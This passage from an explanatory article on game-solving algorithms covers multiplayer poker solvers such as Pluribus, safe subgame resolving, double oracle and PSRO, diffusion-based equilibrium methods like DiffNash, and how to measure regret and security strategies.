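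These figures include a statistical correction for luck. *Playing the Player* (2025) points out that Pluribus lost to the humans overall before the correction, and objects that the correction compares the program with a stronger version of itself. But GTO Wizard's paper describes the correction as unbiased, and the uncorrected score over 10,000 hands depends too much on luck to show which side played better.

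CFR is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium with six players, though it still keeps average regret low and eliminates strictly dominated actions. Brown and Sandholm aimed to beat humans instead, partly because they doubted that an equilibrium strategy would be the right one to play. The methods may have worked partly because, as *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) notes, many hands have only two players left after the first betting round. The rest of such a hand is close to a two-player zero-sum game.

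For two-player zero-sum games, there are ways to recompute part of a strategy during play without making the whole easier to exploit. No comparable guarantee existed for three or more independent players until November 2026, when Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, proved a conditional one. It limits how much recomputing one player's strategy in part of a game can raise the largest regret of any player. The limit is the sum of four quantities that a program can compute:

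- what the player could already have gained by changing strategy in that part of the game
- how far the new strategy falls short of that gain
- how much the opponents can gain there by best responding to the new strategy
- how much the players' total payoff can change, which is zero in poker unless the house takes a fee.

In three-player Kuhn poker, a standard way of recomputing raised the largest regret by more than 0.02 antes in 29% of cases. In Leduc poker, a somewhat larger game, it did so in 2%. Keeping the old strategy whenever the limit exceeded 0.02 prevented every such increase, but it also rejected 59% of the new strategies in Kuhn poker and 14% in Leduc. The theorem applies only to searches that go to the end of the game, so it doesn't cover the shortened search in Pluribus. According to Li and Huang, nobody has solved a many-player game on the scale of limit hold'em.

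### Growing a small game

CFR visits or samples the whole game tree. The double-oracle method instead starts with a few actions per player and adds others when they turn out to be useful:

1. Find an equilibrium of the restricted game that contains only the current actions.
2. For each player, find a best response to this equilibrium among *all* the actions in the full game.
3. If no player gains from these best responses, stop. Otherwise, add them and return to step 1.

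In the running example, suppose we start with row 2 and column 2.

| Round | Rows | Columns | Equilibrium of the restricted game | Action added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | Row 2, column 2 | Row 3 |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 2 | Row 3, column 2 | Column 1 |
| 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2 | (0, 1/3, 2/3) and (1/3, 2/3) | None |

The method finds the lower mixed equilibrium without adding row 1. It only has to check that row 1 earns 3 against (1/3, 2/3), less than the 4 the row player already gets.

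Every round except the last adds at least one action, so a finite game can have no more such rounds than there were actions missing at the start, as *CAP-DO* (2026) notes. That paper trains a model on related zero-sum games to suggest good starting actions, and the guarantee still holds. But if the only equilibrium uses every action, as in some of the permutation games discussed earlier, the method has to build the entire table. In nonzero-sum games, step 1 may also be slow, because solving the restricted game is itself a general Nash equilibrium problem.

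*The Hidden Game Problem* (2025) traces the double-oracle method to a 2003 paper by McMahan and others. The best-known method derived from it is *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), in which each "action" is a complete policy for playing the game, usually a neural network. Reinforcement learning trains an approximate best response in step 2, and simulated games estimate the payoffs for step 1. PSRO can therefore work on games that exist only as a simulator. With many players, the table of policies soon becomes large too. If six players have ten policies each, there are a million combinations to simulate.

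PSRO loses the guarantee because training may miss a profitable deviation. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) therefore calls its result an approximate equilibrium. It also notes that programs commonly stop when the restricted game's equilibrium payoff changes little between rounds. This saves time, but a small change doesn't prove that the regrets are small.

Recent work mostly tries to reach an equilibrium in fewer rounds. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2025), in *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO*, store the restricted game as a tree instead of a table. In their experiments, which include a bargaining game, they approached equilibrium faster by training against equilibria that are also sensible in every later part of the tree. *Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) also aims to converge faster.

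### Sampling and gradients

When there are many players, even the expected payoff of a single action is hard to compute exactly. With thirty players and ten actions each, it is an average over 10²⁹ combinations of the others' actions. But it can be estimated by sampling. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the average over 10,000 random plays has a standard error of at most 0.005, however many players there are. Learning rules can use such estimates, but the rules still have the same limits outside zero-sum games.

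If actions are continuous, such as prices or positions on a map, the payoffs don't fit in a finite table. Each player can instead repeatedly move in the direction that raises their own payoff fastest, but this can fail even in a simple zero-sum game. Suppose player 1 chooses a number a between −1 and 1, player 2 chooses b in the same range, and player 2 pays player 1 the product ab. The equilibrium is a = b = 0. If both players take steps of size η, the new values are a + ηb and b − ηa, and the squared distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of 1 + η² with each step until a player reaches the edge of the range.

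Gradient steps also adjust a single action, but an equilibrium may require mixing very different actions. *Online mirror descent* adjusts the whole distribution over actions by multiplying the probability density of each action by exp(payoff/η), then rescaling so that the total probability is 1. A larger η means a smaller change. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of these distributions approaches equilibrium under standard conditions.

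The distribution over actions is hard to represent when each action consists of many numbers. *DiffNash* (Wang, Satish and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into samples step by step and can produce several separate clusters of samples. The program draws actions from the current model and estimates each action's payoff against the opponent's samples. It then trains the next model on these actions, weighting each by exp(payoff/η). To save time, it also reuses old samples, reweighting them to account for changes in the model since they were drawn.

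They tested DiffNash on two zero-sum games. In one, guards and illegal loggers choose positions in a forest. In the other, continuous Colonel Blotto, two players divide a budget among six or ten battlefields. DiffNash's Nash gap, the sum of the two players' regrets, was 35.6% lower than the strongest baseline's in the forest game and 24.7% lower in Blotto.

Both figures compare DiffNash's total over all versions of a game with the lowest total of any single baseline. If we instead use the best baseline for each version, the reductions in the totals are about 29% and 3%. An earlier diffusion method, DiffFP, did slightly better than DiffNash in both Blotto versions with symmetric payoffs. DiffNash's remaining gaps are also substantial, reaching 623 in the largest forest, which has 7,100 trees worth 1 each.

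For the symmetric Blotto games, Wang and colleagues computed reference solutions with double oracle on a fine grid. With six battlefields, double oracle took 21 rounds and ended with 42 allocations and a gap of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ on that grid, compared with 0.94 for DiffNash. Double oracle did so well because best responses in that game can be computed exactly. Learned methods are for games where no exact method is available.

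### Measuring regret in a large game

Measuring a player's regret requires finding a best response to everyone else's strategies, which is usually much easier than finding an equilibrium. If the game tree fits in memory, one pass from the endings back to the start finds an exact best response. In larger games, the response has to come from a search or a trained policy, and it may not be the best one.

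A weak responder makes a strategy look better than it is, because any response it finds gives only a lower bound on the regret. When both players randomise evenly in the running example, the row player's regret is 1/3, but only switching to row 2 improves the row player's payoff. A responder that tried only rows 1 and 3 would estimate the regret as zero.

The same problem can arise inside a solver. Li and Huang found that the solver's usual estimate of how well a strategy resists an opponent was too favourable at 33 of 40 information sets, because it used the opponent's average strategy during training instead of a true best response. The published forest gaps are also estimates, from a 20-round search that keeps the 10 best of 50 candidate responses and perturbs them in each round.

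It is therefore sensible to use the strongest responder available, preferably several of different kinds, and report the largest regret any of them finds. Choosing the highest of many noisy estimates would exaggerate the regret, so the final response needs to be evaluated on a fresh set of random plays, as in the forest tests. A responder should also be able to find known weaknesses in a deliberately flawed strategy.

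Good results against particular opponents cannot replace this test. Brown and Sandholm note that AI systems beat top humans at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2, but humans learned to beat them after gaining more experience.

Papers also differ in whether they report the largest of the players' regrets, the sum, or half the sum. In one of Li and Huang's examples, the regrets change from 1 and 1 to 0 and 2, so the largest regret doubles while the sum stays the same.

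### What low regret protects against

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player is safe if the *opponent's* regret is low. If the opponent could gain at most 0.01 by switching strategy, no switch can lower the player's payoff by more than 0.01, because one player's gain is the other's loss. This holds even if the opponent switches by mistake or out of spite.

This fails in other games, because the opponent can greatly reduce the player's payoff by making a switch that gains the opponent nothing. In the running example, the row player's payoff at the lower mixed equilibrium falls from 4 to 2/3 if the column player always plays column 1. The column player loses nothing by doing so, because both columns give them the same payoff.

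With three players, it fails even if the payoffs add up to zero. Suppose only player B has a choice. If B chooses left, everyone gets 0. If B chooses right, player A loses 1 and player C wins 1. B gets 0 either way, so every strategy is an equilibrium, and A's payoff depends on which one B chooses. Similarly, in a known family of equilibria in three-player Kuhn poker, the second player loses 1/48 of a chip per hand on average but can shift winnings between the other two players without leaving equilibrium.

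A player who needs a guaranteed minimum payoff in such games can instead compute a security strategy, by treating all the other players as a single opponent who wants to minimise the player's payoff.
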